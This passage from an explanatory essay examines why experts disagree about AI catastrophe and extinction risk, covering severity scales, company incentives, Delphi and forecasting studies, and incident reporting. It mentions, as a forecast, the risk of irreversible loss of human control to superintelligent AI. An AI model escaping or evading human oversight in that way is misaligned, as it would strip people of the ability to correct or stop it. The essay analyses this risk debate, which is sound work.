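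The two sides may also be describing different parts of the same forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and haven't put probabilities on the alternatives. Someone could accept their median and still think there was a 10 per cent chance of something far worse. Makrehchi (2025) takes roughly this position in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, comparing AI with nuclear technology for its worst risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and with earlier computing for the way it spreads. The two sides would still disagree about what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal, and this argument depends on the worst outcomes being unlikely as well as far from the median.

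Different reference classes explain the results of the forecasting studies better than missing data does, because they account for why two camps read the same evidence differently. They don't explain why a person picks one class over another. People sometimes change their minds. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

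### Which losses matter most

Two experts could agree on every probability and still disagree about which risk is worst. Suppose both think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI lets governments watch all their citizens, and a 1 per cent chance that it kills a million people. One may care most about the surveillance because it is much more likely, or because a society that has lost its freedom may never recover it. The other may consider a million deaths worse than any loss of privacy.

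The Delphi scale had to settle such questions to be usable. It puts permanent authoritarian rule over the world on the same level as just over a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues accept that 100 million might be a fairer match. It has no category for harm to animals or AI systems, although one expert named the neglect of AI welfare as a top concern. Experts who disagreed with the scale's priorities could have followed its wording or adjusted their answers to fit their own values, and readers can't tell which they did.

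Values therefore explain much of the disagreement about priorities, and probably some of the variation in the severity scores. They explain very little of the gap over extinction. Whether AI will have killed everyone by 2100 is a factual question, and a person's view of how bad that would be shouldn't affect the answer. (It may do so anyway, if people who dread an outcome spend more time imagining how it could happen.)

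### Who gains from the definition

A more suspicious explanation is that people describe the harm that serves their interests. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, a 2026 article in The New Republic, observes that companies such as Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. The charge is plausible because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, which appeals to investors and military customers. Warnings about a future superintelligence can also distract from the harm today's products do, and any strict rules they prompt may be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small competitor.

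Some of the warnings are hard to explain as marketing. Huamani (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise advanced AI, said more senior employees are generally more concerned. His claim is more ambiguous evidence, because senior staff know more about unreleased models but usually also own more of the company.

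Anthropic's response to the September warnings is just as hard to interpret. In a statement published by Israel Hayom (2026), the company said the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models. Such an agreement would restrain Anthropic's rivals too, so the company could want it out of concern about AI's risks or out of self-interest.

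The opposite charge is that companies benefit from setting the bar for severe harm very high, as Kasirzadeh feared when she criticised Anthropic's first thresholds. Both charges could be true of the same company. It could talk about extinction in public and define severe harm in its policy as thousands of deaths, and both would make an incident that killed 60 people look minor. But this would show only that the company had a motive. People's interests also don't predict which side they take, since Amodei and LeCun both founded AI companies and disagree completely about the danger.

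Company interests can't account for the Delphi results either. Only 9 of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company. Suppose all nine rated dangerous capabilities and gave all 100 points to catastrophe. The average for the other 111 raters would still be

(120 × 21.5 − 9 × 100) ÷ 111 ≈ 15 per cent.

Academics and campaigners have interests too, since both alarm and a reputation for debunking it can attract grants and attention. Interests probably have more effect on which views the public hears. Quartz argues that researchers with moderate views rarely get noticed because they offer neither salvation nor extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned from Coxon's resignation post that researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction, and an online panic followed.

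### What would narrow the disagreement

The easiest improvement would be an agreed severity scale, which Saeri and colleagues suggest settling through a separate Delphi study. The scale could rate deaths, money and political harm separately instead of merging them into one level, close the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and state whether to count only the harm that AI adds. Experts would then be answering the same question. A better scale would do little to resolve the dispute over existential catastrophe, because both groups in the later study already had the same definition and their estimates still differed by a factor of 167.

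Compulsory incident reports would supply some of the missing cases. Suppose reports showed 1,000 AI incidents a year costing more than $1 million, 100 costing more than $10 million and 10 costing more than $100 million. Each tenfold increase in cost makes incidents ten times rarer, so if the pattern continued, an incident costing more than $100 billion would happen about once in a hundred years. Forecasters could then use the evidence to debate that estimate. Voluntary reports would be a poor basis for it because companies could leave out their most embarrassing incidents.

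The estimate would still depend on the assumption that large disasters arise in the same way as small ones. People who fear a superintelligent system reject that assumption, so a long series of minor frauds and break-ins might not reassure them. Reports of near misses and failed safeguards would be more relevant, but the state laws require few of these. Makrehchi proposes a broader test that both sides could use. If audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, ordinary regulation works for AI, and if harm grows faster than oversight, the case for treating AI as an exception becomes stronger. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor also have reason to support better reporting, because they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy.

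Checking forecasts about the next few years can show whose judgement to trust, but the results so far are mostly inconclusive. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament predictions that had come due and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The typical expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the typical superforecaster in 2035, but one did so in July 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to give their low estimates of AI risk somewhat less weight, though predicting a mathematics result is very different from predicting a catastrophe.

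Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. Most of the disagreement concerns what happens after 2030, when AI may be far more capable, and no earlier result can test that directly. It is also hard to write questions that both matter and can be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting site that put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 at 95 per cent, but defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

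The Delphi estimates come due sooner. With at least 10 per cent for 18 risks and at least 5 per cent for the other six, the panel's averages imply that the number of risks to cause a catastrophe by September 2030 should be at least

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

This sum is valid even if the risks are linked. But a single disaster could count under several risks, and links would make it more likely that several catastrophes happen together or that none happens. If none has happened by then, that will be evidence, though not proof, that the panel was too pessimistic. Deaths will be easy to score, financial losses that AI only partly caused will be harder, and a "global breakdown of truth and trust", which the scale also counts as a catastrophe, will be almost impossible.
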